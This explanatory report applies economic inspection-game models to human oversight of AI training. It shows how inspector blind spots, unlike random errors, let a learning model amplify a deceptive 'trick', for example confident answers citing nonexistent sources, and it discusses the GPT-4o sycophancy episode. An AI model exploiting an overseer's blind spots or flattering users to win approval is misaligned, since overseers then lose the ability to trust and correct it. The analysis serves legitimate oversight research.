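# Random errors and systematic blind spots in human inspection of AI outputs

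## Spot checks, and the assumption that the inspector can recognise a fault

Human inspection of AI outputs means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced (an answer, a piece of code, an action it is about to take) and judges whether it is acceptable. Developers use these judgements to train the system, and later the people who use the finished system approve its work or stop it. In this report, the person judging is called the inspector, and an AI system trained to win the inspector's approval is called the learner. Inspectors miss some faults by chance, in a hurried reading or on a bad day, and miss others because they reliably overlook faults of that kind.

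*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight becomes hard in practice once agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, work at superhuman speed and scale. According to Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, which CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* repeats, new users let every action through without review in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% as they gain experience. The experienced users also interrupt more often, so they are still supervising, but they have adapted by moving from approving each step to something closer to spot checks.

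If people can check only a few outputs, does it matter how the checkers err, or only how often? According to a well-known argument in economics, a few checks can be very effective, provided they come as a surprise. This also assumes that the inspector can tell good work from bad.

### How human approval trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. Then they show people several answers to the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and use those preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good any piece of text is with a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm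 adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Partly because of cost, people judge only a sample of the answers, and the reward model, which imitates them, judges the rest. Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a rating from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The reward model can learn any pattern in the human verdicts, including a pattern of mistakes, and apply it to answers that no person reads.

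Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly instead of relying on human approval. When they do use human approval, it can come from users as well as hired raters. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

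### Control lost from tier to tier

Economists encountered the problem of sparse inspection in large firms. Owners cannot watch a thousand workers, so they hire managers to do it, and more managers to watch the managers. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that some control is lost at each tier and that this loss limits how large a firm can profitably grow. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out.

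Part of his evidence came from psychology. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his account of experiments in which Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, each copying the previous version, it had become a recognisable cat. In a firm, the losses multiply. If 90% of an instruction reaches the middle manager intact and 95% of that reaches the worker, the worker receives 85.5% of the original. If each step preserves a fraction *a*, a firm of *n* tiers keeps *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the owner's intentions, or about 66% when *a* = 0.9 and there are five tiers.

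Size is limited because each new tier raises costs by a larger factor than revenue. If each manager oversees *s* people, one more tier multiplies the number of production workers by *s*, and the wage bill by roughly as much, but multiplies output by only *a* times *s*. For any *a* below 1, another tier eventually costs more than it brings in, so the best size is finite.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that this depends on how the supervision works. They took *a*, which Williamson had simply assumed, and tried to derive it from what a worker would choose to do. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the model. A worker decides what fraction *e* of the week to work. With probability *p* the employer finds out what *e* was and pays only for that fraction of the full wage *w*. Otherwise the employer presumes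 a full week and pays *w*. The worker therefore picks the *e* that maximises

*p* · *u*(*we*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w*) − *v*(*e*),

where *u* is the satisfaction that pay brings and *v* the burden of working. The more likely the check, the more the worker works.

If the workers know exactly when the supervisor will come, they work only while someone is watching. Getting a hundred people to work half the week then takes fifty weeks' worth of supervision every week. The supervisors must be watched for just as long, and so on up the hierarchy to an owner who has only one week to give, so loss of control does limit the firm in that case. If the workers cannot tell when the check will come, a short visit could catch them idle at any point in the week, and one supervisor can keep many people at work.

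Surprise checks also stop the losses from accumulating. Suppose an owner who supervises full time can keep ten workers working for 90% of the week. The owner can instead hire ten supervisors on the same terms. Each supervises for 90% of the week, so each can give nine subordinates as much attention per person as the owner gave the original ten. The firm then has 90 workers, or 810 with another tier and 7,290 with one more, and everyone in it is as likely to be checked as the original ten were. As long as supervising ten workers earned the owner more than a single full-time worker produces, profit grows without limit as tiers are added. Calvo and Wellisz write in their abstract that there is "no limit imposed on the firm size" when employees cannot tell when they are being monitored.

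Unannounced spot checks with a large enough penalty make compliance worthwhile even when the inspector checks few acts, a result this report calls the random-supervision guarantee. The penalty matters as much as the surprise. In the 1978 model, the harshest penalty the employer can impose is withholding pay, so the chance of a check has to stay constant as the firm grows. If one owner watches more and more people alone, their effort falls towards zero.

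The claim about firm size is disputed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn hold that it survives only with "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee treats the claim as sound and reports that it holds under several more realistic variations. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two models, but the result is also disputed. Mookherjee finds a limit on size in one version of Qian's model, but the limit comes from an unexplained assumption that managers' effort contributes directly to output. Goubko and Mishin (2008), in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, read Qian as showing that loss of control cannot stop a firm from growing. This dispute over how many tiers a firm can have matters little for inspection, because it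 doesn't affect the useful and more modest claim that unpredictable checks discipline people even when nobody is watching.

### What a check has to reveal

With probability *p*, the employer learns the true value of *e*. The supervisor never misreads the situation and, by assumption, reports it honestly. Shirking takes only one form, time not worked, and any check exposes it.

Suppose instead that a clerk who types figures from handwritten forms can shirk either by leaving the desk or by staying and guessing at the illegible entries. A supervisor on a surprise visit can see whether the clerk is there but cannot tell a guessed figure from a carefully deciphered one. If visits catch one absence in five, the clerk risks a penalty by leaving the desk but not by guessing. A clerk who guesses collects *w* with or without a visit, so *p* has no effect on the clerk's pay, and the clerk does best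 by taking no care over illegible entries. Visiting every hour would not help, because it would make absence riskier and leave guessing as the safer way to shirk.

By contrast, a supervisor who can spot both kinds of shirking but is half asleep on three visits in ten lowers the clerk's chance of exposure from 20% to 14%, whichever way the clerk shirks. The owner can make up the difference with more visits or a stiffer penalty, so the guarantee can still hold. But it requires that a check have some real chance of exposing shirking, whatever form the shirking takes.

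Later economists relaxed other assumptions of the model. Mookherjee describes versions in which supervisors may be lazy, so the firm judges them by their workers' output or cross-checks the reports of supervisors whose areas overlap. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, supervisors may report dishonestly, because the worker can bribe them to suppress evidence. But Tirole's supervisor either learns the truth or learns nothing, and is never misled. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2019) lets the supervisor receive a wrong signal about a worker's effort. That is closer to the position of someone reading AI output, who may study a faulty answer in good faith and approve it. Cross-checking will not reveal a fault that both supervisors miss.

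Part of Williamson's original worry survives here too. He thought control would be lost even among people who shared their superior's aims, because information degrades as it passes from person to person. Calvo and Wellisz answered the part of his argument about effort. A surprise visit can make a worker try harder, but it can't supply information that the visitor never had. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop provides no meaningful control over AI agents if that person gets the wrong evidence, and that oversight needs, among other things, an independent basis for judgement.

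### Two proofreaders

An inspector can approve an unacceptable output, which is a false acceptance, or reject an acceptable one, which is a false rejection. A proofreader commits the first error by passing a misprint and the second by "correcting" a properly spelled word.

These errors have different names in different fields. Machine-learning papers usually count "acceptable" as the positive verdict, so they call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative. In inspection theory, the terms are miss and false alarm. Security writers count "dangerous" as the positive verdict, which reverses the machine-learning terms. For instance, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% false-negative rate for Anthropic's Auto Mode, an automatic filter on the actions of its coding agent, using Anthropic's figures. The 17%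 are overeager actions that the filter let through, so they are false acceptances.

Wrongly accepting an output and wrongly rejecting one can each be a random or a systematic error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly acceptable. A tired proofreader who overlooks one misprint in ten, wherever it appears, makes random errors. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature, such as style, topic or format. A proofreader who catches nearly every misprint in English words but only two-thirds of those in foreign names makes systematic errors. A blind spot is the extreme case, a set of unacceptable outputs that the inspector almost never catches, such as misprints in footnotes when the proofreader never checks footnotes.

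If the tired proofreader and the footnote-skipper check the same book, with 180 misprints in the text and 20 in the footnotes, each will miss 20, and a publisher who only counts misses will rate them equal. If the typesetter, who pays for every misprint the proofreader finds, then learns that it is safe to hurry the footnotes, the next book might also have 200 misprints, but with 150 of them in the footnotes. The tired proofreader would again miss about 20, while the footnote-skipper would miss 150.

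Real tiredness seldom spreads errors so evenly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on principal-agent theory (the economics of delegating work to someone who knows more about it than you do), observes that over long stretches of monitoring, attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Drifting attention may cause an inspector to miss any fault, while familiarity makes the inspector more likely to miss the faults seen most often. Drift also produces a pattern if it sets in every afternoon and the last chapters are always checked then.

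As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Noise here is roughly the random part of the error, and bias is the systematic part. If the rule holds, human raters are more like the tired proofreader, who misses errors at random, and AI raters are more like the one who skips footnotes and misses every error in them. But human raters still have some bias, and even if it is low on average, they may miss every fault of a particular kind.

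### A worker and a learner

The typesetter in the example and the workers Calvo and Wellisz describe know the odds of a check and the penalty they would face, and they decide how hard to work before any check takes place. A threat can therefore restrain a worker who has never been caught. Training, by contrast, responds to scores already given, making answers like those that scored well more likely and answers like those that scored badly rarer. A penalty that exists only on paper changes no score. If the inspector has never marked down a certain fault, and the reward model has not learned to do so either, nothing in the training process has discouraged it.

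A worker also has to discover a blind spot before exploiting it, and a typesetter might go a whole career without noticing that nobody reads the footnotes. The learner can exploit one without noticing it, because it produces many varied outputs, a few happen to fall in the inspector's blind spot, and approval makes those more frequent. This requires the learner to reach the blind spot often enough in training for approval to reinforce it, so even a large one does no harm in training if the learner never reaches it.

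Something like this probably happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote afterwards that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and it thought the new feedback signal had likely amplified a shift towards flattery and validating users' doubts and anger. Its tests before release mostly looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had been measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

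## What each kind of error does to the incentive to comply

A worker who knows the odds of a check can weigh the expected penalty against the effort saved by a shortcut. Suppose the clerk with the handwritten forms spends effort worth *c* on typing a batch carefully. The supervisor checks a batch with probability *p*, and a clerk whose batch fails the check loses *L*, which might be a fine, withheld pay or the job itself. If the supervisor never errs, a careless clerk can expect to lose *pL*, so care is worthwhile when *c* is at most *pL*. Economists have long used this comparison to study law enforcement. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies it to factories, which install pollution controls only if these cost no more than the chance of an inspection times the fine.

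### What random errors cost

Now let the supervisor err at random. Call the rate of false acceptances among bad batches β and the rate of false rejections among good ones α. The careful clerk now expects to bear *c* + *pαL*, because good work sometimes fails too. The careless clerk expects to lose *p*(1 − β)*L*. Care is worthwhile if

*c* + *pαL* ≤ *p*(1 − β)*L*,

which rearranges to

*c* ≤ *p* · *J* · *L*, with *J* = 1 − α − β.

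*J* measures how well the inspector tells good work from bad. It is 1 for a perfect inspector and 0 for one who guesses, since a guesser fails good and bad batches equally often. *Discouragement through incentives* (Vinogradov and Shadrina, 2018) derives the same condition for an entrepreneur facing environmental inspectors, and *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) derives it for a would-be thief facing a fallible court.

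The smallest penalty that works is *c*/(*pJ*). If care costs 10 and the supervisor checks one batch in ten, the penalty must be 100 for a perfect supervisor (*J* = 1), 143 at *J* = 0.7 and 200 at *J* = 0.5. No penalty works if *J* is zero or below, because careless work is then no more likely to fail than careful work. For any *J* above zero, a finite penalty is enough. The employer can also keep the penalty at 100 and check more often, which at *J* = 0.7 means one batch in seven.

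Nuclear inspectors face this trade-off between the quality and the number of checks. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) consider a European storage site with about a hundred sealed casks of spent reactor fuel, where a thief would have to break one seal to get enough plutonium to cause concern. Suppose the inspectors want to discover a theft within six months on average. They can visit once between annual inventories and check 84 seals, twice and check 50 each time, or three times and check 46 each time. A visit that covers 50 of the 100 seals will miss a single broken one half the time, but the extra visit makes up for this. Weaker visits are less efficient, however, because the total number of checks rises from 84 to 100 to 138.

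In practice, the penalty is limited. Heyes cites legal maximums, political resistance to severe but rarely used fines, and the offender's wealth. Some large firms put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which lowers the limit further. If the clerk's employer can impose a penalty of no more than 150, a supervisor with *J* = 0.5 has to check at least two batches in fifteen. Random errors therefore increase the number of checks needed, and an employer with too few supervisors may not be able to do them all.

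### Good work that fails the check

Rejecting good work weakens the incentive to comply as much as missing faults at the same rate, because α and β reduce *J* equally. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) give a simple example in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*. If a court convicts half of all offenders and fines them $50, the expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from the offence. If the court also convicts one innocent person in ten, innocent people face an expected fine of $5, and the court deters only those who would gain less than $20 from the offence. Deterrence would fall by the same amount if the court convicted no innocent people but only 40% of offenders.

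Rizzolli and Stanca tested this on students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and could take €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief and nobody else was fined, 29.2% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole, and when every thief was fined but so were half of the honest students, 86.5% did. In a second experiment, where new participants each made a single decision, 75.0% stole when some thefts were missed and 91.7% when some fines were wrongful. Wrongful fines therefore weakened deterrence more than the formula implies, probably because the students were risk-averse and an honest student who was fined had nothing left. The gap disappeared when the experimenters adjusted the starting sums so that stealing offered the same gain in expected satisfaction under both kinds of error. Expected gain was not the only influence on the students' choices.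 A thief could expect to gain nothing without errors and €5 with them, yet some students in every condition refused to steal.

False rejections also do harm that *J* does not capture, because they can make honest work less attractive than doing something else. Suppose careful typing is worth 2 more per batch to the clerk than the next best job, after allowing for the effort. One supervisor wrongly fails 10% of good batches and passes 20% of bad ones. Another wrongly fails 30% of good batches and passes no bad ones. Both have *J* = 0.7, so both need a penalty of 143. At that penalty, the careful clerk loses an average of 1.43 per batch to the first supervisor's mistakes and stays. Under the second supervisor, the average loss is 4.29, which exceeds the advantage of 2, so the clerk leaves. A harsher penalty would only make leaving more attractive. Vinogradov and Shadrina find the same problem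 for an entrepreneur, who may stay with an old technology that needs no inspection even though a new one would be better for everybody.

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004) argues that blaming the wrong person, unlike misjudging an act, need not weaken deterrence. A driver who might be ticketed for somebody else's speeding runs that risk whether or not they speed, so it gives them no reason to speed. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that every ticket sent to the wrong driver lets the real speeder go, which does weaken deterrence. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, reports that economists have reached no consensus and that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. When a person inspects AI outputs, false rejections usually come from misjudging the work itself, so Lando's exception rarely applies.

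Lando's other point, which matters more here, is that when people can choose how careful to be, and not just whether to be careful, the fear of a false rejection can push them past the required standard. For example, a clerk might type every form twice. Heyes mentions this kind of over-compliance among polluting firms, as do Vinogradov and Shadrina.

An inspector can't eliminate false rejections just by becoming more lenient because, as Avenhaus and Krieger note, the chance of missing a violation generally approaches certainty as the chance of a false rejection approaches zero.

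### The fault that is easiest to hide

So far we have assumed that the supervisor is equally likely to catch a bad batch however the clerk spoiled it. If some shortcuts are harder to detect than others, each shortcut *s* has its own *Jₛ* and saves its own amount of effort *cₛ*. The clerk will work carefully only if *cₛ* ≤ *p* · *Jₛ* · *L* for every shortcut. When all shortcuts save the same effort, this condition holds for all of them if it holds for the one with the lowest *Jₛ*, so the average *Jₛ* is irrelevant.

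A clerk can choose among twenty equally convenient shortcuts and works under one of two supervisors, neither of whom ever rejects good work. The first supervisor catches nineteen of the shortcuts on every check and never catches the twentieth. The second misses 30% of bad batches at random, whichever shortcut the clerk took. If clerks picked shortcuts at random, the first supervisor would catch 95% of the bad batches checked and the second would catch 70%. But a clerk who knows the first supervisor's blind spot will always use the twentieth shortcut, because its expected penalty is *p* × 0 × *L*, which is zero for any *p* and *L*. The second supervisor can deter all twenty shortcuts with a penalty of 143, despite having the lower average catch rate.

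A supervisor who catches the twentieth shortcut once in a hundred checks is hardly better off. The required penalty is then finite, but at 10,000 it is far more than most employers could collect from a clerk.

Inspection-game theory, which grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s, defines a good inspection by this worst case. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a statistical test in which an opponent chooses what the tester will see. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, summarise the solution. For any test, the violator picks the method of violation most likely to escape it. The inspector decides how many false alarms to tolerate, then picks the test that minimises the violator's best chance of escape. A test that does very well on average but always misses one method of violation therefore scores as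 badly as no test.

The harm from a blind spot depends on which shortcuts it hides. A shortcut that saves the clerk only a little effort may still lose the employer a great deal. For example, guessing one digit of a bank account number saves the clerk a few seconds but can send the employer's money to a stranger.

### When hiding costs something

Using a blind spot may take work. A clerk who guesses at illegible entries has to make the guesses look plausible, and a factory that hides its waste needs somewhere to put it. Call this effort *k*. Suppose the supervisor catches open shirking, such as leaving the desk, on every check but never catches guessing. The clerk then compares the effort of careful work, *c*, with the expected loss from open shirking, *pL*, and the effort of hidden shirking, *k*. Careful work is the clerk's best option only if *c* is at most *pL* and at most *k*.

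Let *c* be 10, *p* be 0.1 and *k* be 4. With a penalty of 30, the clerk leaves the desk because the expected penalty is only 3. With a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 5, so the clerk stays and guesses at a cost of 4. The clerk still guesses at a penalty of 10,000. Once *pL* rises above *k*, this clerk switches from open to hidden shirking, and tougher enforcement has no further effect. The supervisor's records look much better after the switch, because checks that always found a bad batch at a penalty of 30 never find one at 50, although every batch is still bad.

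Clean records can be badly misleading. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the pollution sources classed as fully compliant with air limits actually were. Regulators labeled a source "compliant" by default unless they had shown it to be in violation, and Heyes doesn't attribute the discrepancy to concealment.

A harsher penalty can still help if clerks differ in how easily they can hide. Clerks whose *k* is above 10 will switch to careful work once *pL* reaches 10, and only the skilled guessers will keep guessing. But *k* can fall with practice. If learning to guess plausibly has a one-time cost of 200, hiding costs 2 per batch over a hundred batches and 0.2 per batch over a thousand.

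Heyes reviews several models in which polluters pay to avoid detection or punishment. In his own 1993 model, firms invest in what he calls "uninspectability". A factory might build clean but useless sections so that an inspector who samples parts of the plant is less likely to pick a dirty one. In the United States, where inspectors must begin outside the perimeter fence, it might buy the surrounding land to keep their sensors at a distance. Heyes found that more frequent inspections or larger fines encourage this spending and can leave the environment worse off. More thorough inspections discourage it, provided that thoroughness makes each dollar spent on hiding less effective. He therefore recommended fewer but more thorough inspections than models without concealment suggest.

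Fighting the penalty after being caught can have similar effects. In a 1994 model by Nowell and Shogren, which Heyes also describes, a firm can spend money contesting enforcement, and a larger fine may lead to more illegal dumping, while making legal dumping cheaper always reduces illegal dumping. The clerk's case shows why. Lowering *c*, for instance by giving the clerk more legible forms, makes careful work more attractive relative to both open and hidden shirking, and once *c* falls below *k*, the blind spot is no longer worth using.

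Some early arms-control games also let a violator avoid exposure by accepting a loss. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Maschler in which this loss is a fraction γ of the full penalty. The violator therefore never has to lose more than that fraction, however severe the full penalty is.

### Surprise in timing and surprise in content

The guarantee that Calvo and Wellisz derived depends on workers not knowing when a check will come. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) uses public transport to show what happens when some people do know. A passenger with no scruples is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a ticket check times the fine equals the fare. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check one journey in twenty. Munich's rate of checking was roughly right by this standard, and in theory the fines should have covered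 the cost of the inspectors, but according to the city treasurer they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

Inspectors in plain clothes would solve that problem, but they would not catch a forged ticket that they could not tell from a real one. A passenger with such a ticket doesn't need to know when the inspector is coming, because the passenger already knows the ticket will pass. Unannounced checks make the timing unpredictable but don't make the content of the check any less predictable.

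An inspector can sometimes make the content unpredictable too, by secretly varying what they look at. The proofreader who never reads footnotes could toss a coin before each chapter and read its footnotes if the coin lands heads. This works for gaps in attention, but it can't help a proofreader who doesn't know Latin find misprints in Latin quotations. Likewise, a programmer reviewing AI-written code could check randomly chosen files at random times and still approve every security flaw of a type they have never learned to recognise.

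### More supervisors above the supervisors

Suppose managers check supervisors the same way supervisors check clerks. A manager rereads some of the batches a supervisor has judged and decides whether the supervisor did the job properly. If all errors are random with *J* = 0.7, and effort and the chance of a check are the same on every tier, everybody in the firm must stand to lose 143 instead of 100. Where the penalty is dismissal, the employer has to make each job worth 143 more than the worker's next best option, so random errors add to the wage bill at every tier. Each person's incentive depends only on the errors of whoever checks that person, so these errors do not multiply from tier to tier as Williamson's losses did.

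The premium may vary within the firm. Calvo and Wellisz found a reason to pay essentially identical employees different wages at different levels of the hierarchy. A firm would plausibly spend more on keeping supervisors diligent, since one idle supervisor leaves a whole group of clerks unchecked.

If every tier shares a blind spot for guessed figures, *J* for guessing is zero on each of them, and adding more tiers with the same blind spot does not make a clerk any less likely to guess. A supervisor who approves guesses will pass every check, because the managers cannot recognise a guessed figure either. A supervisor who learns to spot guesses and fails those batches will do worse, because the manager sees apparently good work rejected and marks it as the supervisor's mistake. The managers' blind spot therefore gives supervisors a reason to ignore guesses they could learn to spot.

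A finite penalty can still deter guessing if only the supervisors have the blind spot. Suppose that managers reread one in ten of the batches that supervisors check, and can spot guessed figures and penalise the clerk for them. One batch in a hundred then gets a check that can expose guessing, so a penalty of 1,000 would deter it. That is ten times the penalty needed if supervisors could spot the guesses themselves. Similarly, a panel of inspectors who all read the same output needs at least one member who doesn't share the others' blind spot.

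### When the inspector also chooses

All these calculations take *p* as given, but an inspector who expects everyone to comply has little reason to keep checking, and once the checks stop, people have little reason to comply. In the basic inspection game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, the inspector checks just often enough to leave the other party indifferent between complying and violating, and the other party violates just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. Random misses in this game therefore lead to more violations as well as more work for the inspector. If they halve the chance that an inspection catches a violator, the rates of inspection and violation both double, as long as inspecting remains worthwhile.

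Kolokoltsov and colleagues report George Tsebelis's argument that in such games a harsher penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it, because inspectors inspect less often once offenders become more cautious. In their own version of the game, the inspector collects the fine, and a larger fine does reduce violations.

Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy in advance, including a willingness to raise a certain number of false alarms, can bring about full compliance where an inspector who only reacts cannot. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that the same random schedule works better if the inspector commits to it, because the other party then acts legally for as long as inspections remain. An AI developer could make such a commitment by having a program draw outputs for human review at a fixed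 rate, regardless of how good recent results have been.

In Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002), the inspector chooses when to check. A plant manager can start polluting at any point in a fixed period, say a year, and an inspector can make one secret visit. The longer the pollution goes undetected, the more the manager gains and the inspector loses. If the inspector always came in March, the manager could wait until April to start, but if the manager always started in April, the inspector would come soon after. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose their times at random. Calvo and Wellisz assumed that checks come as a surprise, whereas in this game the inspector does best by making the check a surprise.

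The inspector in this game may also miss pollution or raise a false alarm, at fixed rates. When false alarms are negligible, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula for the expected duration of undetected pollution reduces to *e*^−(1 − β) of the year, where β is the miss rate. That is 37% of the year if the inspector never misses, 50% if the inspector misses three times in ten, and the whole year if the inspector always misses. An inspector who sometimes misses should come earlier. Under the best strategy, the average visit date moves from mid-May to mid-April as the miss rate rises from zero to 30%.

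False alarms do less damage here than in the compliance condition. If the inspector never misses pollution but raises a false alarm on 30% of visits to a clean plant, the expected duration rises only from 37% to 39%. The manager faces no penalty for a false alarm in this game, so false alarms do not make honesty less attractive. Their only effect is that the manager learns the year's one visit is over and can start polluting at once.

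Rothenstein and Zamir assume that a perfect inspection at the end of the year exposes everything the visit missed, and Avenhaus and Krieger make the same assumption about the annual inventory of spent fuel. In their models, a blind spot in the earlier visits can therefore delay discovery but not prevent it. If a thief could open and reseal a cask without leaving a trace, the theft would go undetected until the inventory, even if inspectors checked all hundred seals on every visit. Someone reviewing AI-written code usually has no such final inspection, so a flaw that the reviewer cannot recognise may stay in the program until it causes a failure or an attacker finds it.

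## Why a learner finds what a fixed inspector never catches

Training makes the kinds of answer that score above average more common, so a learner doesn't have to weigh penalties as the clerk does. The direction of training therefore depends on the average approval each kind of answer gets.

### Random errors slow training down

Suppose a fraction *r* of the answers of some kind are acceptable. The inspector approves acceptable answers at a rate of 1 − α and unacceptable ones at a rate of β, so the expected approval is

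*r*(1 − α) + (1 − *r*)β = β + *J* · *r*.

Every kind of answer gets the same β, which cancels when the algorithm compares each answer with the average. Only the difference in correctness remains, multiplied by *J*. With *J* = 0.6, a 30-point lead in correctness becomes an 18-point lead in approval, so the better kind of answer stays ahead.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) build their survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, on this relation. Like most of the theory below, the survey concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the inspector is a program, such as a set of tests for code. The same algebra applies when the inspector is a person.

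Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the relation implies for a whole training run. They treat a prompt as a choice between a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong, and track the probability *w* that the learner picks a wrong one. They study GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences by the spread of the scores. In the simplest case, *w* changes at the rate

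−η · (*J*/σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Every factor except *J* is positive, so *J* alone sets the direction. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the learner learns nothing. Below zero, learning reverses and wrong answers take over, as they would with an inspector who approves 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. When *J* is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect inspector. The predicted reversal at *J* = 0 also appeared when Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python code.

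Random errors slow learning, and in practice a training run of fixed length may also end with lower accuracy, as Gupta and Joshi report. Late in training, ten times as many steps cut the remaining error a hundredfold if the inspector never rejects good work, but only tenfold if it sometimes does. Nearly all answers are correct by then, so an inspector without false rejections gives almost unanimous verdicts, and dividing by their tiny spread magnifies the few deserved rejections. False rejections keep the spread wide, which weakens this effect. The learner also sees only a handful of answers per prompt, which adds chance fluctuations.

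Checking only a random sample of outputs has a similar effect. If the algorithm ignores unchecked outputs, an inspector who reads one in ten needs ten times as many outputs to give the same number of verdicts. If the developer counts unchecked outputs as approved, the expected approval is (1 − *p*) + *p*(β + *J* · *r*), where *p* is the chance of a check, so a difference in correctness produces a difference in expected approval only *pJ* times as large. The clerk's incentive to comply depended on the same product, but careful work took effort, so a small *pJ* could make it not worthwhile. The learner in this model doesn't have to weigh effort against approval, so any *pJ* above zero moves training toward correct outputs.

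### An honest style and a trick

Suppose a learner answers in one of two styles. In the honest style, it tries to solve the problem and is correct 30% of the time. In the other style, called the trick, it gives a confident answer that cites a nonexistent source and is never correct. Before training, the learner uses the trick for 1% of its answers. The table gives the average approval for each style, counting unchecked outputs as approved.

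| Inspector | Honest style | Trick |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 20% random errors both ways | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 20% random errors, one output in ten checked | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Blind to the trick, otherwise perfect | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Blind to the trick, one output in ten checked | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When the inspector's errors are random, the honest style stays ahead and the trick becomes less common, but when the inspector has a blind spot, every update makes the trick more common. Before training, the inspector with the blind spot looks much better. It gives wrong verdicts on 1% of outputs, compared with 20% for the inspector with random errors, and its *J* is 0.99 rather than 0.60.

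More frequent checks by the blind inspector increase the trick's lead. The lead is 0.07 when the inspector checks one output in ten and 0.70 when the inspector checks every output, because each check can reject an honest failure but never the trick.

*J* is a poor guide here because it averages over whatever the learner produces. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random error rates stay constant throughout training, whereas systematic error rates change as the model learns to trigger or avoid the errors. At the start of the example, the blind inspector accepts 1.4% of wrong answers. This rises to 59% when half of all answers use the trick, and to 100% when they all do. *J* stays above zero until no honest answers remain, so anyone applying the rule for random errors would predict steady improvement throughout.

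For the trick to be approved less often than honest work, the inspector must catch it more often than honest work fails. If the catch rate is *d*, the trick's approval rate is 1 − *d*, which falls below honest work's 0.30 only when *d* exceeds 70%. For a learner that solves 90% of the problems honestly, a catch rate just above 10% is enough, but for one that solves only 5%, it must exceed 95%. A partial blind spot therefore does the most damage on hard problems.

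With the clerk, a heavier penalty could make up for a low chance of detection. It doesn't help here if it applies to every rejected answer, because honest failures incur it too. With a penalty of *F* for each rejection, the trick's lead over the honest style is (0.7 − *d*)(1 + *F*), so raising *F* never changes which one scores higher on average. The developer would have to penalise the trick more heavily than an ordinary mistake, which requires an inspector who can tell them apart. No penalty works if the inspector never recognises the trick, but if the inspector recognises it one time in ten and ordinary mistakes carry no penalty, a penalty above 6 makes the trick score worse on average than the honest style.

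### How a rare trick spreads

A behaviour with frequency ε turns up about once in 1/ε samples. Each training run by Egashira and colleagues generated 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. In a run of that size, a behaviour with a starting frequency of 1% has a 92% chance of appearing in the first step. At one in 10,000, it would appear about 13 times over the whole run even if training never reinforced it. At one in a million, it would have only a 12% chance of appearing. A behaviour with a starting probability of zero never appears, because, as Rad and colleagues show, this kind of training only reweights what the model can already do.

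Once the trick has won some approval, its growth compounds. In one version of the theory, each update multiplies the trick's odds by a factor that depends on its lead in approval. If that factor is 1.07, the trick goes from 1% of answers to half of them in 68 updates. It takes 136 updates from one in 10,000 and 204 from one in a million. A trick a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many samples to find, but only 68 more updates to reach half of the answers.

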